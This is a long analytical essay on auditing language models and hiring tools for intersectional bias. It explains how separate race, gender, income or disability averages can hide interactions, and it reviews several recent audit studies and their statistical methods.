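The argument that separate comparisons can hide a disadvantage is best known from US employment law. The legal scholar Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, criticised courts for looking at race or sex alone when an employer may treat Black women worse than both Black men and white women. Crenshaw called this problem intersectionality. Gupta and colleagues similarly say that one-attribute audits can't detect the gaps that combined disadvantages produce, but this is true of only some of these gaps.

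Crenshaw's first example is a lawsuit by five Black women over layoffs at a General Motors (GM) car plant. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed only one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor, and hired 137 Black women in 1973. In January 1974, GM cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, starting with the most recent hires, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

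The trial court considered sex and race separately. It found no sex discrimination, partly because GM had employed women for years, although Crenshaw points out that these women were white. It recommended merging the race claim with another case against GM. The judge wrote that the women could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld part of the decision on other grounds and sent the rest back.

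White women who had worked at the plant for years would lower the layoff rate for all women, and long-serving Black men would do the same for Black workers. Neither average would show what happened to Black women. But the case doesn't establish that Black women lost more than the sum of a race effect and a sex effect. GM had kept nearly all women out of assembly work until 1970, so a comparison of women with men might well have shown a gap too. Measuring any loss beyond that sum would require separate layoff rates for Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

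### How a system can pass every separate test

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a program accepts every Black man and white woman but rejects every Black woman and white man. The acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, so an audit of gender alone or race alone would find no disparity.

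This is an invented example, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data on US communities. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey of the field, a 2019 follow-up found that common methods for making programs fair often satisfied the test for each attribute but still failed it for combinations of attributes.

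Such methods bring the separate averages closer together, but the combinations can still differ. Chatbot developers have no obvious reason to equalise the grade level of explanations in this way, so perfect cancellation in a tutoring audit would be a coincidence, and partial cancellation is more plausible.

### Sums and interactions

Suppose an auditor measures the grade level of explanations for students who are high- or low-income and able-bodied or disabled. If the two labels have separate effects that simply add up, the grade for a student with both disadvantages should be:

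additive prediction = (low-income only) + (disabled only) − (neither)

The interaction is whatever remains:

interaction = (both) − (additive prediction)

In the first example, each label lowers the grade by one.

| Additive | High-income | Low-income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied | 12 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Disabled | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Average | 11.5 | 10.5 | 11 |

The additive prediction is 11 + 11 − 12 = 10, which matches the actual grade, so the interaction is zero. In the second example, the student with both disadvantages gets a simpler explanation than the sum predicts.

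| More than additive | High-income | Low-income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied | 12 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Disabled | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 11.5 | 10 | 10.75 |

The prediction is again 10, so the interaction is −1. For each attribute, the separate averages differ by 1.5 grades, the mean of a one-grade gap in one half of the table and a two-grade gap in the other. Grades with no interaction (12.25, 10.75, 10.75 and 9.25) would give the same averages. An auditor who saw only the averages could therefore find both biases but couldn't tell whether they interact.

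The last example has the same structure as the program that accepts only Black men and white women.

| Masked | High-income | Low-income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Disabled | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Average | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Low-income students get harder explanations than high-income students if they are able-bodied and simpler ones if they are disabled. An audit of either attribute alone would miss this because the averages for low-income, high-income, disabled and able-bodied students are all 11. If the two effects were additive, students with both labels would average 12 + 12 − 10 = 14. Their actual average is 10, so the interaction is −4.

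Whether two disadvantages interact can depend on the scale. Suppose a model recommends 40% of applicants with neither disadvantage, 20% of those with either one, and 10% of those with both. Each disadvantage halves the rate, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. But each disadvantage alone also lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, so adding the two effects predicts a rate of 0% for applicants with both, ten points below their actual rate. An auditor should choose the scale before looking at the results.

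### Four things an audit can miss

Critics who say that one-attribute audits miss something can mean any of these things:

| What the audit missed | Example | Does finding it take combined profiles? |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute that nobody tested | Type of college, in the tutoring audit | No |
| A total gap wider than any separate gap | Two grades in the additive table | No |
| A true interaction | The extra grade in the more-than-additive table | Yes |
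| An ordering that flips within a subgroup | The income gap in the masked table | Yes |

Another one-attribute audit can cover an attribute that the first one left out. An auditor can also predict the combined gap for two attributes by adding their separate gaps. If a low-income label and a disability label each lower the grade by one, the predicted gap is two grades. The auditor would still need to test profiles with both labels to confirm the prediction.

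The total gap still matters. A low-income disabled student gets an explanation two grades simpler whether or not the effects interact, and an auditor who lists only the separate gaps understates that. But a wide total gap is not evidence that the combination has an effect of its own. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM GerryMandering* that many audits count a combination as intersectional if it fares worse than each label alone, which can happen when the separate effects simply add up.

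An early language-model study, *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues, 2021), mixes two meanings of intersectional bias. The researchers had eight versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo write sentences about people described by 280 combinations of gender, religion and disability. They hypothesised that the biases for single labels would not reveal every bias against a combination, which is a claim about interactions. But they defined intersectional bias as any sufficiently large difference in the tone of the sentences, which also covers differences that are just the single-label biases added together.

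The order of the income groups can flip between disabled and able-bodied students only if income and disability interact. If their effects simply add up, the income gap is the same for both groups of students, so it can't change direction. An interaction can also leave the order unchanged. In the more-than-additive table, low-income students get simpler explanations whether or not they are disabled.

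Flips matter most for anyone trying to correct a bias. In the masked example, suppose a developer raised the level of every explanation for low-income students by one grade. The income gap would shrink from two grades to one among disabled students but grow from two to three among able-bodied students.

### One label or a full profile?

The averages in these tables come from full profiles, which state both attributes. The tutoring prompts stated only one and left the model to infer the other. The two designs can produce different results for what looks like the same question.

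Researchers who show people full profiles in surveys call the effect of one attribute its average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. For income, this is:

average effect = Σ p(b) × [g(low-income, b) − g(high-income, b)]

Here b is a combination of the other attributes, p(b) is its share of the profiles, and g is the grade level. The result depends on which profiles the auditor includes. In the masked table, low income raises the grade by two for able-bodied students and lowers it by two for disabled students. If half the profiles describe disabled students, the average effect is zero and income looks harmless. If a tenth do, the average effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 grades.

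With a single-label prompt, the model in effect supplies the shares itself, and they may differ between labels:

single-label gap = Σ p(b | low-income) × g(low-income, b) − Σ p(b | high-income) × g(high-income, b)

This is a simplification, because a model need not settle on specific values for the details a prompt leaves out. But it shows how the two designs can give different results. If the model treats every student as able-bodied unless the prompt mentions a disability, the single-label gap in the masked example is 12 − 10 = 2 grades. The auditor would find a bias that doesn't show up in the balanced average, but would wrongly conclude that the model gives harder explanations to low-income students in general.

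Crenshaw noticed a similar problem in another case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. Judges doubted that a Black woman could represent all female employees because she had complained of discrimination against Black women. Crenshaw replied that a claim of discrimination "against females" only appears more inclusive because it leaves race unstated. A prompt about "a low-income student" likewise only appears more inclusive because it leaves race unstated.

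Unstated details can also inflate a gap. In the additive table, the income label lowers the grade by one. If the model assumes that 30% of low-income students and 10% of high-income students are disabled, the single-label gap becomes 10.7 − 11.9 = −1.2, with the extra 0.2 coming from assumed disability.

#### Do models really change the unstated details?

The best evidence comes from a different use of language models, as stand-ins for people in experiments. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) prompted GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products. When a product's price rose, the model also gave a higher past price for it and a higher price for competing products, although the researchers meant to change only the product's current price.

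The simulated shoppers were most likely to buy at mid-range prices, while about 1,000 real Americans bought less as prices rose. A plausible reason is that the model treated a high price as a sign that everything was expensive. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call such changes "user drift" and propose checking for them by asking questions whose answers should stay the same, such as what race the simulated user is.

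Drift is not always an error in an audit. If a model writes simpler text for low-income students because it assumes they are disabled, a real student who mentions a low income may get that simpler text too. A single-label prompt resembles a student disclosing one fact, and it measures the whole effect of mentioning the label, including the model's assumptions. A full profile is better for finding out why the model responds as it does, because it measures the label's effect while the other stated details stay fixed.

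Full profiles also have a drawback. Gui and Toubia found that adding demographic details made the simulated demand more realistic but didn't fix the problem. They also warn that any detail in a prompt becomes artificially prominent. A tutoring model given a list of seven demographic facts may give them more weight than it would in an ordinary conversation.

When Gupta and colleagues repeated the one-label design, they set all the other attributes to a "neutral baseline" as a compromise. This may not hold those attributes fixed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, described simulated users as liking or avoiding risk and then asked for unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. Changing the attitude to risk also changed some of these choices in 13 models.

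The researchers then tested two remedies on five open models, using 477 scenarios that covered risk and colour as well as a second pair of preferences. When the prompt stated a definite preference on the unrelated matter, the probability of a choice shifted by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of scenarios. When the prompt said the user had no preference, the probability shifted that much in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model.

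These figures are for tastes rather than demographic labels, so they may not carry over to income or disability. They still suggest that an auditor who wants to hold disability fixed should write "able-bodied" or "disabled", and check that a neutral phrase works before relying on it.

### The case for testing one attribute at a time

One-attribute audits make the cause of a gap clear, and they measure gaps more precisely than a combined audit of the same size can measure interactions.

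Suppose an auditor can afford 400 independent explanations and the grades within each group have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, depends on the design:

| Design | What the auditor estimates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 explanations for income, 200 for disability | Each separate gap | 0.28 grades |
| 100 explanations for each of four combinations | Each average gap | 0.20 grades |
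| 100 explanations for each of four combinations | The interaction | 0.40 grades |

The combined design estimates the average gaps more precisely, because every explanation counts towards both attributes. Its estimate of the interaction is much less precise, because it depends on four small groups instead of two large ones. An interaction of half a grade would be 1.25 standard errors from zero, so the auditor would probably miss it. Halving the standard error to 0.20 would take 1,600 explanations.

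The problem gets worse as attributes are added. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that three attributes with two values each, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities give 2,592 groups. Many would contain few people or none. In a group of one, a program's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, which is almost no evidence of how it treats such people.

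Moore faced this difficulty in the helicopter case. Because the court did not let her represent all women or all Black workers, she had to prove discrimination with figures for Black women alone. They held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs, but the group was too small for these figures to prove discrimination. The court reasoned that promoting two more Black women would have brought them to the expected number.

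One response is to demand less precision for small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing it with a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that a limit of 0.01 gives no protection to a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, since even a program that is always wrong about its members would pass.

They propose reporting a range instead:

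range = m ± 1.64 × √[m(1 − m) / n]

If the program's accuracy for a group (m) is 80% and the number of people tested (n) is 25, the range is 67% to 93%. With 2,500 people, it is 79% to 81%. An optimist who presumes the program is fair would use the top of the range, and a pessimist who demands proof of fairness would use the bottom. The optimist's rule could reward an auditor for collecting little data, because a small sample makes it hard to prove a program unfair.

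This objection to combined audits is weaker for language models than for programs tested on real people, because an auditor can invent as many profiles as the budget allows. The audit by Gupta and colleagues has 4,860 American combinations. Testing each one with 84 explanations would take 408,240 explanations per model, far fewer than the number of requests Tonneau and colleagues sent to each model they tested.

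An auditor could also look only at the 262 pairs of labels from different attributes. The 100 profiles that Gupta and colleagues tested would supply enough data for some pairs but very little for others. Even with plenty of data, an auditor running 262 tests would have to correct for false alarms.

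## Do race and gender audits show orderings that separate averages hide?

At least one does. In a large audit of résumé scoring, a small average gap between Black and White applicants hid a penalty for Black men and an advantage for Black women. Researchers have combined race and gender more often than any other attributes in US settings, usually in hiring. In most of the other combined audits, separate averages would have predicted the order, or the published results are too limited to tell.

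### The scores of Black men

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew the work history, education and skills at random from real résumés, then added a name that suggested a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man. Because everything else was random, a consistent difference between the groups must come from the names.

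| Group | Score compared with White men | Chance of scoring 80 or more, compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| White men | 0 | 0 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

When scores are averaged separately by gender and by race, women score 0.452 points higher than men, and Black applicants score 0.074 points lower than White applicants. The race gap is not significant at the 5% level, even with this much data. An auditor who saw only these averages would probably have concluded that the model favours women and that race has little effect on its scores.

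But the model scored Black men 0.303 points below White men, and Black women 0.156 points above White women. The two race gaps nearly cancel, so this is a partial version of the masked table in the previous section. If the separate effects of being Black and being a woman simply added up, Black women would score −0.303 + 0.223 = −0.080 relative to White men. They actually scored +0.379, which is 0.459 points higher than that sum. Judging by the reported significance of the race gap, this interaction is about five standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

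The differences are small on a 100-point scale, though they could matter near a cut-off score. About 35% of all résumés scored 80 or more. The pattern held for jobs with high and low shares of women or Black workers. It also held when the prompt included a full job advertisement, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b in the version they published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In the abstract, they report that "many models" are biased against Black men. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they write "most models" in one place and describe the pattern as consistent across all five in another. The safest reading is that all five favoured women and more than half penalised Black men.

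#### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) could have answered this question in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They asked 14 models whether to call back invented candidates for real US jobs, using names for all four combinations of race and gender, but they report only a race gap and a gender gap. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant race or gender gap, which could mean that names don't affect its decisions or that it treats Black men and Black women in opposite ways.

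The two audits found conflicting results for GPT-3.5. It favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score but called back men 1.92 percentage points more often when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The order of the groups may therefore depend on the task, as the direction of the disability gap did in the tutoring audit.

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, does report results for combined groups. Chupilkin asked 18 models to rate applicants for a loan, a job interview and a flat, using 32 profiles that combined gender, race, age, citizenship and education. Each model rated every profile ten times in each setting. White men without a degree had the lowest average in all three settings, so Black men without a degree must have scored higher, the opposite of what An and colleagues found for men. Chupilkin tested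 newer models and stated race outright, whereas An and colleagues used names, so either change could explain the difference.

### Other hiring audits

An older study, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), instead tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. A hiring system can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. According to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), the models favoured White names in 85% of cases and Black names in 9%, and male names in 52% and female names in 11%.

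The trade publication HR Dive reported that the models never favoured Black men's names over White men's, but a strong preference for White names would produce that result without any interaction between race and gender. A later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), gives stronger evidence of an interaction because it describes the discrimination as especially marked for Black men. If the preferences for White names and for male names simply added up, Black women should have fared worst.

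In another hiring audit, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one version of Gemini penalised Black men but no other race and gender group when it rated résumés for a human resources job. The effect was large (d = 1.3) but significant only before correction for multiple tests. Some models in this audit also gave almost identical ratings within each group, which can make d large even when the gap between groups is modest, because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation.

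*HInter* (2025) estimates how common hidden cases are outside hiring. It changes one attribute in a text, then two together, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Single-attribute tests missed 16.6% of the biases it found against combinations of attributes. The missed cases are not necessarily interactions, because two effects that simply add up can also go undetected when tested separately. Suppose a model calls a film review positive if it gives that label a probability above 50%, and the original text gets 60%. If two changes each lower the probability by 6 points, either one alone leaves the answer the same (54%), but both together flip it (48%).

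### When separate gaps overstate the total

The gap for two labels combined can be smaller or larger than the sum of the separate gaps. Suppose a model gives a White man's application 80 points, a White woman's 82 and a Black man's 83. Adding the two gaps predicts 85 for a Black woman, 5 points above the White man. The sum overstates the gap if her actual score is 84 and understates it if her score is 87. In the GPT-3.5 résumé scores, the sum had the opposite sign from the actual gap.

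These errors arise when an auditor starts from one reference person and changes one label at a time. When the groups are equal in size, though, the average race gap and the average gender gap always add up to the gap between Black women and White men, however strongly race and gender interact. The averages from An and colleagues give 0.452 − 0.074 = 0.378, almost exactly the 0.379 they report. An auditor who checks only this sum could therefore wrongly conclude that there is no interaction. The averages give the wrong gap between people who differ only in race or only in gender, such as Black men and White men.

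#### Which groups should benefit from a policy?

Sainath (2026) reports in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* that separate audits of race and gender overstate the most extreme gap by 26–40%. Sainath had three small open models choose between pairs of outcomes in which the same policy improvement went to different groups. The 15 groups were people in general, men, women, four racial groups, and the eight combinations of race and gender. The improvements covered eight areas, including healthcare, housing and criminal justice, and each model answered 25,200 prompts.

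Sainath turned the choices into a score μ for each group, using a standard model of preferences:

P(model prefers group i to group j) = Φ[(μᵢ − μⱼ) / √2]

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. All three models gave White men the lowest score and gave Black women the highest score among the combined groups. The scores in the table come from Sainath's charts.

| Model | "Women" minus "men" | "Black" minus "White" | Sum | Actual gap, Black women minus White men | Overstatement |
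|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.19 | 2.98 | 5.17 | 4.11 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.15 | 1.63 | 2.78 | 2.04 | 36% |
| Mistral | 1.07 | 1.55 | 2.62 | 1.87 | 40% |

(Sainath's text gives Black women a score of 0.00 in Mistral, but the chart's −0.28 is the figure that produces the reported 40%.)

The overstatement comes mostly from the gender labels. In Qwen, the gap between "women" and "men" was 2.19 when no race was stated, but averaged 1.13 between women and men of the same race. The gap also roughly halved in the other two models. A label may stand out more on its own than next to another label.

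Separate audits would still have found the right order. In every model, scores rise from White to Asian to Hispanic to Black among both men and women, and women score higher than men of the same race. The error in the size of the gap also looks smaller when converted back into choices. Based on the sum, Mistral would choose Black women over White men 97% of the time, compared with 91% based on the actual gap. For Qwen, both figures are above 99%.

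Sainath also tested the models before they were trained to follow instructions. The groups were already in nearly the same order, but the later training made the spread between them 3.6 to 7.3 times as wide. This partly supports the idea that safety training overshoots, since the training enlarged the preference but did not create it. It is less clear whether the preference is a bias, because a question about who should benefit from a policy makes need relevant, whereas a question about two equally qualified applicants does not.

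### Race with occupation, and race with gender

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions designed to attract stereotyped answers. One question describes shop security staff talking to Jesus Vazquez, a taxi driver, and Gary Walsh, a dentist, and asks who was not involved in theft. The right answer is that nobody can tell. In another version, the police find stolen goods in Walsh's bag, so the right answer is Vazquez, which contradicts the stereotype.

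The researchers gave six models 2,880 questions that combined race with socioeconomic status and 5,232 that combined race with gender. On the race and status questions that contained enough information to answer, every model was more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype (72–80%) than when it contradicted one (58–67%).

For race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report the reverse in five of the six models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 91% when the answer fitted a stereotype and 98% when it didn't. These figures are doubtful because, in all six models, the accuracy on questions that contradict a stereotype matches a separate bias score to two decimal places, and there is no reason the two should match. The overall accuracy is also almost the same as the accuracy on questions that fit a stereotype, so questions that contradict one must have been rare. A copying or coding error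 seems likely, and the reversal needs checking before anyone relies on it. The results for race and status don't have this problem.

When the right answer was "unknown", five models chose it at least 99% of the time for race and gender, but only 82–91% of the time for race and status. Llama 3, the weakest model, was right only 24% and 46% of the time. The five models may have done worse on race and status because developers worked more on gender, or because a person's job seems more relevant to the questions.

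Boufaied and colleagues kept only questions about two people who differ in both attributes, so their study can't show whether separate averages would hide anything. If a model wrongly picks the Latino taxi driver as the suspect instead of the White dentist, the cause could be his ethnicity, his job or both. Separating these causes would require the questions the researchers removed, such as ones about a Latino dentist and a Latino taxi driver.

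### What do US audit rules ask for?

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. The city's 2023 rules ask for results by sex, by race/ethnicity and by the two combined. For each group, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = (selection rate for the group) / (selection rate for the most selected group)

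In a case like that of GPT-3.5, the combined figures would show a larger gap than the separate ones. If an employer accepted every résumé that scored 80 or more, the hiring probabilities estimated by An and colleagues imply an impact ratio of about 0.98 for Black applicants and 0.94 for men. The ratio for Black men would be 0.91, because they are compared with Black women, the group selected most often. All three ratios are above 0.8, the traditional warning level in US employment law. The New York rules set no minimum ratio, so they would require an employer to publish such a gap but not to remove it.

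The categories in the 2023 rules do not include income or disability, so an employer could comply without testing either. Federal law bans disability discrimination in employment, but that ban does not require audits. The New York law also covers only hiring and promotion, not tutoring or medical advice.

Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2025 that few laws require audits of hiring tools. Lawsuits may put more pressure on companies. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

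### Do the results carry over to income and disability?

The closest evidence on income concerns education and occupation. In Chupilkin's audit, the separate effects in hiring were 0.37 points in favour of women, 1.14 in favour of Black applicants and 2.13 in favour of people with degrees. White men without degrees, who had none of these advantages, came last, as expected from the separate effects. They were 3.66 points below Black women with degrees, close to the 3.64 points obtained by adding the three effects.

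Chupilkin argues that broad comparisons by race or gender can miss the position of White men without degrees. That is true, but the remedy is to include education in the audit. Separate averages for race, gender and education would have been enough to predict which group came last. The close match between 3.66 and 3.64 doesn't rule out interactions, because those between any two of the three attributes cancel out in this comparison. The order could still flip in the middle of the ranking.

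Education is also a poor stand-in for income. Chupilkin gave every loan applicant the same $50,000 salary, so the result shows how the models treat a degree when income is fixed. BBQ signals status through jobs, which carry their own stereotypes about honesty and intelligence.

Class seems to matter in the text that models learn from. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024), measured which personality traits English internet text associates with combinations of race, gender and class. Groups that included "rich" were associated with more positive traits. But their main method places each trait on separate scales for race, gender and class, then combines them, so it isn't designed to find effects that appear only in combination.

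None of these studies crosses income with disability. The résumé scores give a reason to check whether the income gap is the same for disabled and able-bodied people, but they don't indicate which group would do worse. Even for race and gender, the position of Black men changed between audits. An auditor would also have to state income and disability outright, since names can't signal them as they do race and gender.

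## Are the combined effects larger than the sum of their parts?

In most of the cases tested so far, the combined effects are not larger than the sum of their parts. Gupta and colleagues combined income and disability with other attributes and concluded that the effects "compound non-additively", but separate effects added together could produce gaps as large as those in their American results. Rahul and colleagues designed a test for this question, applied it to a different set of labels and found an interaction in 3.0% of the pairs. A few interactions seem real, including one between caste and class. Most audits are too small to detect any but the largest interactions.

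### Why "worse than each label alone" is too weak

Gupta and colleagues ask whether bias compounds non-additively, "reaching levels of harm greater than any single dimension predicts". This treats two conditions as one, but the quoted condition is weaker than non-additivity because effects that simply add up already meet it. Rahul and colleagues list several audits that use the weaker condition, including the one by Gupta and colleagues.

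An example from Rahul and colleagues shows that the problem also arises when labels affect different outcomes. Suppose a model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression than the Hindu man. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Her distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is larger than the effect of either label alone, even though the labels don't interact.

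They also work out when this happens. Let u and v be the shifts that two labels cause, each written as a list of changes in the outcomes. If the shifts simply add up, the combination still lies farther from the average than either label alone whenever:

u·v > −½ × min(|u|², |v|²)

The dot product u·v is positive when the two shifts point in similar directions, zero when they affect unrelated outcomes, and negative when they oppose each other. Two shifts of equal size meet the condition if the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. On a single measure such as grade level, two labels that both lower it always meet the condition.

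The weaker condition can also miss a real interaction. Suppose one label raises the text's grade level by two and another lowers it by two, so adding the effects predicts no change. If a student with both labels gets a text one grade simpler, the interaction is −1. An auditor who looks only for gaps wider than two grades will miss it.

### Measuring the distance from the sum

Rahul and colleagues instead compare the effect of each combination with the sum of its attributes' separate effects. They wrote 10,000 profiles of fictional Indians. Each profile combines gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste, and places the person in an everyday scene, such as a queue for a ferry. The researchers asked 14 models to rate each person on 82 statements about personality, anxiety and depression, such as "This person is the life of the party", and summarised the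 ratings as nine scores.

Next, they fitted a regression, which estimates a separate effect for every label:

predicted scores = constant + gender + age + orientation + status + religion + caste

Including all six attributes matters because, if the Muslim women in the sample were poorer than average, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction between religion and gender in a comparison that ignored status.

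For each cell, meaning all the profiles that share two particular labels, they average the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The length of that average is the additive residual distance:

δ(cell) = | average of (actual scores − predicted scores) |

If the effects only add up, δ is zero apart from noise. If the Muslim woman in the example is 1.5 points from the position that addition predicts, the departure is 1.5, regardless of direction.

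An additive regression spreads the error from one interaction over neighbouring cells. In the earlier "more than additive" table, the student with both disadvantages got a text one grade simpler than the sum of the two separate effects predicted, but the best additive fit is off by a quarter of a grade in each of the four cells. One strong interaction can therefore produce several flags, and an auditor shouldn't count them as separate discoveries.

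#### Separating interactions from chance

A common way to test a result is to shuffle the labels among the profiles many times and see how often chance alone produces a gap as wide as the observed one. Shuffling removes each label's separate effect as well as any interaction between labels, so two biased labels can produce a "significant" combination even if their combined effect is only the sum of the separate ones.

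Rahul and colleagues keep each profile's predicted scores and randomly reverse the signs of the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a cell has an interaction, its differences mostly have the same sign. Reversing about half of them makes them cancel out. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how large δ gets by chance when the separate effects remain but do not interact.

The researchers tested 738 cells, each with at least 50 profiles. At the usual 5% level, about 37 of these would look significant by chance. To prevent this, they put all the cells on a common scale and recorded the largest value in each of the 2,000 artificial datasets. They flagged a cell in the real data only if its value exceeded 95% of those maxima.

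### What the stricter test found

Nobody knows in advance which real combinations interact, so Rahul and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial data. They rebuilt 150 datasets from three models' real answers, keeping the separate effects but removing every interaction, so any interaction a method flagged would be a false positive. They then added interactions of known size and checked how many each method found.

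| What the method measures | What it compares the result with | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance beyond each label alone | Shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% |
| Distance beyond each label alone | Data that keep the separate effects | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from the sum | Data that keep the separate effects | 0.09 | 84% |

The middle row shows that a better comparison almost eliminates the false flags, but the method still misses most interactions. The 84% somewhat overstates how well the new test detects interactions, because the planted ones were large, at one standard deviation, and copied a pattern that the test had already found in real answers.

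The test is also less reliable on real questionnaires, where answers are whole numbers, because rounding can create an interaction by itself. Suppose a model's underlying score for a person is 3.1 and each of two labels raises it by 0.3. With one label the score is 3.4, so the model still answers 3. With both labels the score is 3.7, and the answer jumps to 4. With rounded data, the test raised a false flag in 20% of the datasets, or 40% if flags caused by rounding also count as false. The published alternatives did so in at least 73%.

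In the real answers, the stricter test found an interaction in an average of 22 of the 738 cells (3.0%) across 13 open models. The weaker criterion flagged 52 cells (7.1%), but only about nine of them were among those 22. It therefore missed about 13 cells where the stricter test found an interaction and flagged about 43 where that test found none.

About a third of the stricter test's flags came from combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation. These interactions sometimes lowered scores. A typical model rated a queer transgender person's anxiety 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. The direction also depended on the wording. With the original prompts, the anxiety score was below the prediction in seven of 12 models, but this fell to five models with one rewording and one model with another.

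The list of flagged cells was not very stable either. When the researchers repeated the test on five models with 5,000 new profiles, about half of the cells were flagged again, though the strongest ones nearly always were.

### Do the income and disability gaps add up?

The figures from Gupta and colleagues allow a rough additive check. When GPT-4o-mini explained engineering exam problems to invented American students, the average gaps were:

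| Comparison | Gap in grade level |
|---|---|
| Able-bodied and disabled | 0.76 |
| High-income and low-income | 0.61 |
| Ivy League and historically Black college | 0.60 |
| White and Black | 0.50 |
| Male and non-binary | 0.29 |
| Sum | 2.76 |

The separate effects of income and disability add up to 1.37 grades. A gap of that size between high-income able-bodied students and low-income disabled students would be a serious disparity, but it would not be evidence that the two effects interact.

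All five gaps add up to more than the headline figure of 2.55 grades, which Gupta and colleagues give for the most privileged and most marginalised profiles. The main text doesn't tie this figure to one country or model. For Indian students and the same model, the gaps for disability, income, college, location and gender add up to only 1.77, so a gap of 2.55 there would exceed the sum. (The text also says that race had no significant effect, although the White–Black gap appears in the paper's table of significant results.)

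As in the earlier examples, these averages can't show whether income and disability interact. The disability gap could be 0.76 grades among both low-income and high-income students, or 1.26 in one group and 0.26 in the other.

#### College and income in India

The best sign of an interaction comes from the Indian half of the audit. High-income students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) received explanations 1.15 grades more complex than low-income students at state colleges. The separate gaps were 0.34 grades for college and 0.43 for income, so the joint gap is 0.38 grades wider than their sum of 0.77.

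Gupta and colleagues report that the 1.15 gap is highly significant, but this shows only that the two groups differ, not that the gap exceeds 0.77. Differences in the other labels might account for the excess. Disability lowered the Indian explanations by 0.50 grades, and a rural location lowered them by 0.30 compared with a big city. If the low-income group had 40 percentage points more disabled students and 60 points more rural ones, those differences alone would add 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38 grades.

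Imbalances that large are possible in small groups. If the comparison used the audit's 100 Indian profiles and the labels were spread evenly, each group would have only about ten profiles. A regression that included all the attributes, like the one Rahul and colleagues used, would show how much of the excess remained.

#### Disability and caste

Gupta and colleagues also compare the effect of disability across castes, which is the right kind of comparison for finding an interaction. They use the official caste categories that govern reserved places in Indian public colleges.

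| Category | Disability gap in grade level |
|---|---|
| Scheduled Tribes | 1.06 |
| General | 0.74 |
| Other Backward Classes | 0.68 |
| Scheduled Castes | 0.54 |

The main text reports that the gap of 1.06 differs significantly from zero. Showing that disability matters more for one caste than another would require testing whether these four gaps differ from each other.

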